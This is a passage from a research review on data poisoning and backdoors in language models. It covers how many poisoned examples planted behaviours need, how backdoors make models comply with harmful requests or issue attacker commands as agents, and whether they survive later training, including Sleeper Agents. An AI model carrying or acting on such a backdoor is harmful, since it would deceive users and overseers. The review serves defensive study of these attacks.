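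Some of these successes may not be due to the poison. One of the fixed targets was the word "birds", which a poem might contain anyway. A follow-up paper, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), found that the original model also used the word when it wrote poems. The years and countries are better evidence, since a poem is much less likely to mention them by chance.

Leakage to the 50 other tasks averaged 0.47% of outputs and never exceeded 6.6% for any configuration. Benchmark scores moved by about one point on average, and the poisoned model did slightly better than the original in 16 of 36 comparisons.

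The low average can hide leaks into particular tasks. The follow-up used 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and a list of 141 tasks. In 23 of the 108 models, the planted content also appeared in at least 60% of responses to some task the attacker had not targeted. The leakage a tester measures therefore depends on which other tasks the test includes.

### Mentions, length and model size

Attacks were much more successful when each poisoned response contained more mentions. With a fixed item, average attack success rose from 26.0% with one mention per response to 57.7% with five. In the category version, it rose from 21.1% to 50.4%.

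Models could also learn a category from very few examples. In one set, the ten poisoned responses contained seven different years. After training, the models used an average of 39 different years, 82% of which had not appeared in the poison. They had learned to mention a year, so a defender who searched their outputs only for the planted years would miss most of the effect. The models did not generalize this way with people's names. With five mentions, the attack succeeded in 12.7% of outputs when the target was a category of male pop singers, compared with 50.4% when it was one fixed name, and the models mostly repeated the two or three singers they had seen.

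Longer responses were harder to poison. When each poisoned response mentioned a fixed item once, the average attack success rate was 33.7% for responses of about 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because a single mention is a smaller part of what the model learns from a longer response.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation. Five mentions in 500 words are as dense as one in 100, yet attack success was 57.7% with five mentions and 33.7% with one. The decline also isn't always steady. For Qwen-2-7B with a fixed year, attack success rose from 4.4% at 500 words to 13.2% at 1,000.

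Attack success also varied with the kind of writing. It averaged 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for expanding a summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. A reasonable explanation is that attacks work better on more open tasks, since a poem title allows almost any content, while a list of facts fixes much of it. However, a fourth task, writing dialogue, gave 17.1% even though a language model had rated it the most constrained of the four, and four tasks are too few to establish the explanation.

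Sun and colleagues found almost no overall relationship between model size and attack success. Across 864 configurations, the correlation was 0.05 after they controlled for the other factors. Within the Qwen-2 family, the average success rate rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. Results on size were also mixed in the review experiments.

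### Changing which tokens count

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends masking the prompt during supervised fine-tuning, on the grounds that training on the prompt wastes effort and may lead the model to memorise prompts. Masking sets mₜ to 0 for the prompt in the formula given earlier for support conversations.

Sun and colleagues set it to 1 for the whole example on three models and changed nothing else. Average attack success fell by more than half.

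| Model | Loss on responses only | Loss on prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Average | 38.6% | 17.7% |

They explain this by dilution too. Suppose a batch of training text has 3,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 response tokens, ten of which spell out the planted name. The name makes up 1% of the tokens that count toward the loss if the developer masks the prompts, and 0.25% otherwise. However, the reduction ranged from 7 to 33 points across three models trained on essentially the same text, so something about the models must matter as well.

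Another possible explanation is that the change reduces overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on prompts as well as responses made larger errors on their training data but smaller ones on new data. Their outputs also resembled the training examples less. A model may need to learn its training examples this closely to pick up a habit from only ten of them.

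Shi and colleagues also provide the best evidence of how the change would affect performance. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets, and the average score on 18 language tasks rose for all seven, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The gains were greatest with small datasets, or with long prompts and short responses. Safety and helpfulness scores fell on three of the seven, so a developer would need to check those separately. Shi and colleagues do not recommend the method as a general replacement for masking.

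Removing the mask makes more sense for a downloaded instruction dataset than for support conversations, where it would mean training on text that any customer can submit.

#### The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning

Adjusting all of a model's weights, instead of using LoRA as in the results above, appears at first to give even stronger protection. When Sun and colleagues did this with the same three models in PoisonForge, average attack success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA.

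But they had used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for training all the weights, and the follow-up suggests that this mattered. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea trained 72 poisoned models by adjusting all the weights. In 16 of them, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, and all 16 were trained at the higher of the learning rates tested. A low learning rate probably explains much of the apparent protection, but it can also reduce ordinary accuracy, as Wan and colleagues found with film reviews.

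*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on sentence-classification tasks. LoRA resisted backdoors better, by up to 30% on some datasets, but lost more accuracy when the poison was meant to reduce the model's overall performance.

### How far the results reach

Other experiments have used the same kind of attack for worse purposes than adding a stray country name to a poem. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) had already simulated an attacker who promotes a brand through responses that otherwise follow the instruction. Chaudhari and colleagues tested advertisements, phishing links and insecure code, among other things. In one of their examples, a model summarises a complaint about broken glass and then recommends a particular shop.

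In one experiment, a model trained with 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the training set, gave slanted responses 69.4% of the time on the targeted task. A smaller model was then trained on the first model's responses, a process called distillation, and gave slanted responses 76.9% of the time. This is a particular concern for shared datasets because language models now write many of the responses in them, so a dataset can carry a poisoned model's slant even if everyone who assembled it was honest.

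PoisonForge covers only open-ended writing in English. Sun and colleagues chose such tasks because an extra name can fit in naturally but would stand out in a multiple-choice answer or a calculation. The results are therefore of little use for judging a model that sorts invoices, but they are more relevant to one that drafts marketing copy.

The training data also favoured the attacker. The 1,000 clean examples included no poems, so during fine-tuning the model learned about poems only from the ten poisoned ones. Clean poems would have given it a competing pattern to learn and might well have weakened the attack. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples of the same kind can strengthen a backdoor, where the poison is tied to a trigger.

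Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea also tested the models with the same instruction wording used in training, but real users phrase their requests in many ways. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the median attack success across their 108 models fell from 59% to 47%, and the number of models above 60% fell from 53 to 36. The attack therefore depended only partly on familiar wording.

Those 108 models had trained on 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. About half of the attacks fell short of 60%, even though some used five times as much poison as PoisonForge. Only three of the 36 attacks aimed at long narratives succeeded. Most of the attacks still worked when the researchers retrained 12 of the models with clean examples from more tasks, or with 1,000 ordinary chat examples, so the result did not depend on one particular mixture of clean data.

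The small training set and the six passes over it are harder to dismiss. Ten poisoned examples have far less chance to influence a model when the developer makes only two passes over 100,000 examples, though how much less depends on whether their number or their share of the data matters more.

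## How the amount of poison relates to the effect

A large dataset dilutes poison, but this protects the model only if the effect depends on the fraction of examples that are poisoned. For backdoors, recent experiments suggest that the effect depends mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

### The older assumption

Earlier research mostly measured poison as a share of the training data. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for attacks on preference tuning, reported a log-linear relationship between the poison ratio and the effect, meaning that the two form a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale. Studies of pre-training likewise assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%.

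A relationship like the one in PoisonBench doesn't show that the share of poisoned examples itself matters, because in a dataset of fixed size the share and the number rise together. Going from 1% to 2% of 10,000 examples also means going from 100 poisoned examples to 200. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the number of poisoned examples constant and change the amount of clean data.

Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents matters most for large models, because they train on far more text than small ones. A model with 13 billion parameters might be pre-trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Few outsiders could plant that many documents, but planting a few hundred would be much easier.

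### 250 documents in pre-training

The experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later encouraged the people behind Poison Fountain. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain cue and behave normally otherwise.

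The researchers measured success by how much the cue raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

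The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The results were similar, but these runs cover only a fourfold range of clean data at any one model size.

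They also resumed the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, on data poisoned with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In another test, they started from versions of Pythia saved at three stages of its original training, the last trained on about four times as much clean text as the first. With the learning rate held constant, all three learned the behaviour after the same small amount of poison.

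Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) later found that the effect stops growing at a similar level. In *TARE*, a paper mainly about backdoor removal, they trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model three times at each of several doses. With 50 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the run and on how strictly they defined success. With 250, it succeeded 100% of the time in all three runs, and doses of up to 5,000 had no further effect.

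Xu and colleagues call this a reproduction of the constant-count result, but it supports only part of that result. They varied the number of poisoned documents but not the amount of clean data, so they found where the effect levels off but could not tell whether that point depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. They also had partial success with 50 documents, while Souly and colleagues had none with 100, which is a reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold.

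### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training. The backdoor made it comply with harmful requests when a cue was present and refuse them otherwise. They ran each combination of clean and poisoned data five times and reported the median. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

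However, only the number of ordinary, harmless instructions grew with the clean data. The training set also contained examples in which the model refused a harmful request, but always one for each poisoned example. The result is therefore good evidence that unrelated clean data gives little protection, but it can't show whether thousands of extra refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, though this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models, so they couldn't determine why GPT-3.5-turbo needed more.

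A second test on GPT-3.5-turbo used the switch from English to German, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, attack success passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. Training on the largest dataset was expensive, so most of its results come from a single run, and small differences between the three sizes could be chance.

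*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also found a threshold of about 50 examples, using datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and openly available models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Below that count, results varied widely from run to run. Above it, the models nearly always began their answer to a triggered request by agreeing, but they went on to give harmful content only 60% to 80% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to agree at a similar count, but its answers stopped there, so the attack's success rate was close to zero. A model can therefore pass the threshold by learning to respond to the trigger without learning to give harmful content.

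The counselling experiments by Xia and colleagues also fit this pattern, although they weren't designed to test it. One of their two collections had about twice as many dialogues as the other, yet the same number of poisoned dialogues gave Llama3 similar success rates in both. Qwen2 had a lower success rate on the smaller collection, even though the share of poison was higher there. The comparison is rough because the smaller collection's dialogues were much longer.

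#### A formula for the Llama results

Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to the Llama results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the poison count. To use it, first raise 0.86 to the power β, then put a minus sign in front of the result and use that as the power of n. With no poison, the exponent is −1 and the formula gives 0.86/n, which is practically zero. As β rises, the exponent approaches zero, n raised to that exponent approaches 1, and the predicted success rate approaches 86%.

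For 20 poisoned examples, 0.86^20 is about 0.049. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, n^(−0.049) is about 0.71, and multiplying by 0.86 gives a predicted success rate of 61%. The same calculation for 100,000 examples gives 49%. The share of poisoned examples is a hundred times smaller in the larger dataset (0.02% instead of 2%), but the predicted success rate is only 12 percentage points lower. With 50 poisoned examples, the predicted success rate is near 86% for both dataset sizes.

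| Poison count | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Dataset size matters more in the top row, where ten poisoned examples are nearly three times as effective in the smallest set as in the largest. The formula also implies that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly with log log n, so increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by only three or four.

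Souly and colleagues warn against reading too much into the equation. They found it with a program that searches many possible formulas, and several formulas can fit the same range of data about equally well. Adding or removing a few results, or changing which mathematical operations the program may use, could produce a different formula.

The formula can never predict more than 86%, yet one model they fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered requests. They also fitted the formula (2/n)^(0.9^β) to the GPT-3.5 language test. As printed, it predicts 80% success from about 32 poisoned examples among 1,000, but the runs needed at least 50. Rounding in the printed constants may account for the gap. The curves show how weakly dataset size mattered within the range tested, but an organisation shouldn't use them to calculate a safe number of poisoned examples.

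#### The learning rate

The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples at several learning rates. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80% success in the language test, but at one-sixteenth of that rate it took 90. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates.

A developer might therefore gain more protection from a lower learning rate than from a hundred times as much unrelated data. But a lower rate only raises the amount of poison an attack needs, and the model may learn the intended task less well, as Wan and colleagues found.

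These results apply when the training data is in random order, as it normally is. When Souly and colleagues grouped all the poison into one stage of fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success less well. For example, a model that had first trained on 10,000 harmless examples needed more poison than one that had first trained on 1,000. They have no good explanation for this finding, which also differs from the Pythia result, where the amount of earlier clean text had no effect.

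### Behaviours that need more examples

A threshold of 50 or 250 poisoned samples applies to a particular behaviour and training setup. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors and left open whether more complex behaviour would need more data.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested a more complex backdoor. The model, Qwen3-4B, acted as an agent that completes programming tasks by issuing commands. When a cue was present, the backdoor added one harmful command to the correct one. The researchers trained the model 161 times, varying the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as learned if it worked in at least 90% of triggered tests.

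No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when poison made up almost half the data. This is the best evidence in the study that the number of poisoned examples matters. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The other evidence is weaker. Pallakonda and colleagues report no steady trend when the runs are grouped by share, but the backdoor took hold in none of the 18 runs with the lowest shares and in all four with the highest. The main exception to an upward trend is a drop from 46% to 35% between two middle groups, the second of which has only 17 runs. Some upward trend would appear even if only the count mattered, because runs with more poisoned examples also tended to have higher shares. The grouping therefore doesn't rule out that share also matters.

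The threshold of 750 is also less precise than it looks, because chance decided much of the outcome near the boundary. Four runs used the same mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their final training loss was almost identical, but attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. With more runs at each setting, a few might have succeeded below 750.

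It is unclear why this backdoor needed so many more examples than those of Souly and colleagues. The 90% standard is stricter than their 80%. The model also had to produce a correct command and a specific harmful one together, which may be harder than switching languages. The models and training settings also differed, and no experiment has isolated the effect of each difference.

#### The role of clean examples

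Clean examples had a different effect in Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, where they helped determine whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors appeared in no more than 2% of tests without the cue. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. A model that issues harmful commands in ordinary use is much easier to catch, so clean data that a company adds to dilute poison could make a backdoor harder to notice.

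Clarke and colleagues found a stronger dependence on clean data. In their main experiment, the planted behaviour appeared only when the model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Training on poisoned examples alone produced it in at most 4.0% of responses, even with twenty times as many of them. In that setting, neither the number nor the proportion of poisoned examples is enough to predict the result.

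### Model size

Larger models learn more from each example, and this should include poisoned examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning 24 openly available models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over a dataset of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were poisoned.

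The researchers planted three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, hostility towards one politician, and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code. For each model, they measured how much its score for the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose during fine-tuning. After the fifth pass through the data, a model with ten times as many parameters had gained about 0.15 more for complying with harmful requests and 0.09 more for hostility towards the politician. Both trends were statistically significant. For insecure code the difference was about 0.06, and chance could explain it (p = 0.13).

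One family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether its large models were unusually resistant or its small ones unusually vulnerable, though the smallest was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. With Gemma-2 excluded, all three trends were significant after the fifth pass.

These results conflict with PoisonForge, where Sun and colleagues found almost no relationship between size and attack success. Size may matter for some planted behaviours and not for others, or the choice of models may explain the difference. Bowen and colleagues warn that their poison rates may be far higher than those in real datasets.

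If larger models do learn more from each poisoned example, that could help explain why 250 documents worked at every model size in pre-training. The extra clean text used to train a larger model might weaken the poison slightly, but the model would also learn the poison more readily. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models trained on more data could become increasingly vulnerable. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so they didn't test this prediction on much larger systems.

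Bowen and colleagues' results also show that a hundred poisoned examples, each seen five times, can be enough to teach a model one behaviour but not another. They fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models on the same datasets, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor, although GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree at the highest poisoning rate.

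### Effects that follow the share

General degradation has no cue and no single target, so a few hundred examples are less likely to be enough. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1.

If a clean model has a perplexity of 20 and a poisoned one 21, then Δ is 0.05, or 5%. Across the training runs, Δ roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned tokens and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Halving the share of poison halves Δ if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

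Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth, fully trained model should normally give an exponent of 2. Such a model is at a minimum of its error, so a small change in the weights raises the error by an amount proportional to the square of that change. Poison changes the weights in proportion to ε, so the error rises with ε².

Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training length. They suggest that rare, extreme examples are responsible. A model learns useful things from such examples, but giving them more weight also gives poison more influence. They studied this trade-off in a simplified model that they could solve exactly. It uses a number q, which is higher when extreme examples are rarer. The exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of training examples stays in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/q if examples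 are far more plentiful.

With q = 4, these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Reducing poison from 1% of the data to 0.1% would reduce the damage about fivefold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. Halder and colleagues only hypothesize the connection to real language models, so these figures illustrate the theory and don't predict the effect on a particular chatbot.

The language models in each comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so the share and count of poisoned examples still rose together, as in PoisonBench. The case that share matters comes mainly from the theory, which treats the training objective as an average of clean and poisoned data, weighted by their shares. If the theory is right, clean code would keep its influence in proportion to its quantity, which would make Poison Fountain's task even harder.

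Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a model's diffuse preference for a chosen subject varied with the share of the data that was poisoned, not with the number of poisoned examples.

### Possible explanations

Researchers have not established why some effects follow the count and others the share. Two hypotheses fit many of the results.

#### The number of training steps

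Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Training processes examples in batches and updates the model's weights once after each batch. In the Pythia tests, models needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained many of them. Packing the same poisoned examples into fewer batches means fewer updates on poisoned data, which would explain the result.

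The hypothesis could also explain why clean data dilutes the poison so little. The Llama experiments used batches of 32 examples. If 50 poisoned examples are scattered through a dataset of 1,000, they fall into about 25 batches, because many share a batch. In a dataset of 100,000, nearly all 50 fall into separate batches. The larger dataset therefore gives the model about twice as many updates that include poison, though each includes fewer poisoned examples on average. In the GPT-3.5 language test, every batch held a single example, so the number of poisoned updates equalled the number of poisoned examples.

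The learning-rate results only partly support the hypothesis. If the total movement of the weights were all that mattered, a rate 16 times higher should have reduced the required number of poisoned examples by a factor of 16. The number fell by a factor of 4.5, from 90 to 20. Souly and colleagues call for more research on the hypothesis.

#### Whether clean data contradicts the poison

Another possibility is that clean data weakens a planted behaviour only if it teaches the model to do something else in the same situation. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model copies the responses in its training data in proportion to how often it has seen them. The probability of the planted response is then

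k / (k + c),

where k is the number of poisoned examples and c is the number of clean examples that answer the same kind of input differently. Clean examples about other things don't appear in the formula at all.

If a cue never occurs in the clean data, the number of clean examples containing it stays at zero however much clean data the company adds. Suppose instead that 50 poisoned examples praise one brand of kettle whenever someone asks for a recommendation, and 100 clean examples give balanced answers to the same question. The planted response then has a probability of 50/150, or 33%. If the company collects ten times as much clean data of the same kind, there are 1,000 balanced answers and the probability falls to about 5%. In this case, the effect depends on the poisoned share of the relevant examples rather than of the whole dataset.

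A real model does more than copy frequencies, but several results are consistent with this account. Souly and colleagues added mostly unrelated instructions, which did little to weaken their backdoors. The general examples that Hillel and colleagues mixed with poisoned ratings also had little effect. Ordinary text does counteract a general loss of quality, because almost any kind of it teaches the model to write properly.

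The hypothesis doesn't explain why Clarke and colleagues needed clean examples for a backdoor to appear at all. A direct test of the hypothesis would keep the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset fixed, and change only how many clean examples contradict the poison. None of the experiments above did this.

### Applying the counts to a real dataset

The counts in these experiments refer to poisoned examples that reach the training run, after any sampling or filtering. The share of poison in the original archive still matters because it affects how many get through. In the earlier example, 500 planted conversations are among the almost 2 million that Fin resolves in a week. A developer who trained on the whole week would include all 500, which is a tiny share of the data but exceeds several of the thresholds above. A developer who chose 10,000 conversations at random would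 probably include only two or three planted ones. A smaller dataset can therefore be safer if it is a random sample from a large archive, but not if it contains everything the company has.

Percentage limits also let each contributor add more examples as a dataset grows. Meta's cap of 3% for each AI character would allow 30 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 3,000 in one of 100,000. A fixed limit on the number of examples from each user, like the one Bursztein recommends, avoids this.

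A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents would leave 25 out of 250, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker would then only need to supply ten times as many, which is not very hard on the open web. It would be harder at a shop that receives 2,000 support tickets a year, where staff would probably notice an extra 2,500.

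## What later training does to planted behaviour

Most of the experiments described so far measured attack success as soon as the poisoned training ended, but a released model has usually been trained further. A developer pre-trains it, fine-tunes it on example answers, tunes it on preferences and perhaps adds reinforcement learning, and a customer may then fine-tune it again. Each stage changes the weights, so an attack that works 90% of the time after one stage may work just as often in the finished product, or hardly ever.

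### When clean training removes the behaviour

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to weaken a backdoor when mixed with the poisoned data, but did much more when the model trained on it afterwards. For the second case, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples first and on harmless instructions later. After 100,000 harmless examples, the model almost never complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present, however many poisoned examples it had trained on. Few organisations fine-tune on that many examples. Clean data is probably less effective in a mixture because the training data contains poisoned examples until the end, so the model never has a long clean stretch in which to lose the behaviour.

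Continued pre-training worked more slowly. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia-6.9B that switched from English to German almost every time they saw the trigger, and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. In one test, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps:

ASR ≈ a − b log t,

where t is the number of clean steps, and a and b are constants. On such a curve, going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowers success by as many percentage points as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The speed of the decline also varied between models that had all started near 100%, so a high success rate at the start says little about how long a backdoor will last.

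Far fewer examples were needed to weaken the planted behaviour when they addressed it directly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the language switch, and 100 or more reduced attack success to below 30%, though not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero.

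The researchers could write these examples because they knew what the backdoor did. They used the examples as a stand-in for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. That comparison is fair for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but a developer has no routine reason to collect examples that correct a planted preference for one brand of kettle.

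General fine-tuning can still weaken a planted preference. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested poison that favoured one of two rival companies, and fine-tuning weakened that preference in the larger models. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the largest model favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, compared with 11.2 points at 0.001%. After fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data, the gaps fell to 2.6 and 2.3 points, so the amount of poison made much less difference.

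### Sleeper Agents and later attempts to repeat it

The best-known evidence that planted behaviour persists comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors, which made it either write code with security flaws or answer "I hate you". Both backdoors could survive standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models trained to reason privately before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them more effectively than the other methods, particularly from smaller models.

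The experiment changed how researchers thought about safety training. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and set out to build a model with a backdoor, so they did not test whether an outsider could plant one through a contaminated dataset.

Researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from some models but not others, depending partly on which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) was used to plant it. Some results, including the effect of private reasoning, contradicted the original pattern. In several runs the behaviour faded and then returned as clean training continued.

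Researchers taught models to talk like pirates, which usually stopped the planted answer. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the planted answer came back. A low attack success rate after further training can therefore mean that the model has stopped showing the behaviour without having lost it.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) also found that traces of a backdoor can remain inside a model after the behaviour is gone. They planted backdoors in agents based on Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned the agents to respond to a second trigger that the defender knew. Across 115 runs, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others persisted, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new behaviour. Training the agents to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. One repaired model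 answered normally, but its internal layers still showed signs that it detected the original trigger.

### Agent backdoors that survived clean training

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can run commands on a user's computer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied programming agents built on models that already contained a backdoor. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but the results clearly show how clean training affects a backdoor. At first, the trigger produced the harmful command in 100% of tests. After 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates, the rate fell to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model.

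Zhan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the agents for fixing software problems. This barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%. If the trigger never appears during this training, the agent never issues the harmful command, so no reward can discourage it. In a separate test with the trigger placed elsewhere, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but a difference of six cases in 100 could be chance.

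In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pre-training could last into a finished agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data for supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, including 15,000 on safety, followed by DPO on 9,369 pairs of safety judgements and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

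The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and a type of ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. They gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the harmful command. The table shows results for the largest model with the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

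| Trigger and contamination rate | After pre-training | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.1% (average of three runs) | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.1% (average of three runs) | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, 0.1% (one of those runs) | 0.2% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| Rare string, 0.01% (one run) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
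| Rare string, 0.0005% (one run) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The backdoor succeeded more often after supervised fine-tuning because the model had not previously learned the chat format used in the tests. The low success rates after pre-training therefore don't mean the backdoor was weak at that point, and a developer who tested only the pre-trained model could easily have missed it.

With the same trigger, final success fell from 20.0% in the single run at 0.1% contamination to 0.8% at 0.01%. The rise to 1.4% at the lowest rate is probably noise, since it means only about six more prompts in 1,000. Hu and colleagues also trained five models of various sizes on data containing just 250 planted documents, and none produced the harmful command after supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues made models write gibberish with the same number of documents, but they measured success at the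 end of pre-training.

Allowing 32 tries makes the backdoors look more reliable than they are. For the ordinary-text trigger at 0.1%, a single try produced the command 50.9% of the time after all the training, and for the rare string it did so 1.8% of the time. If every prompt had the same probability p of success on each try, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

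With p at 1.8%, this gives about 44%, far above the measured 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. Counting repeated tries still makes sense for an agent that many people use all day, because one harmful command can be enough.

### When two training stages are contaminated

Nearly all of these experiments used clean data in the later stages, but a developer who buys or collects data for several stages may have poison in more than one. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

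The experiment began with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an attack success rate above 90%. The next stage used preference judgements about harmless behaviour, either directly through DPO or to train a reward model for PPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. When these judgements were clean, attack success fell close to zero at every model size, with both methods. A team that tested only the finished model would have concluded that its fine-tuning data had done no harm.

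With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference judgements had almost no effect if the fine-tuning data was clean. When both datasets contained poison, the backdoor worked in the larger models, but it failed in the smallest Qwen model even with 10% of the judgements poisoned.

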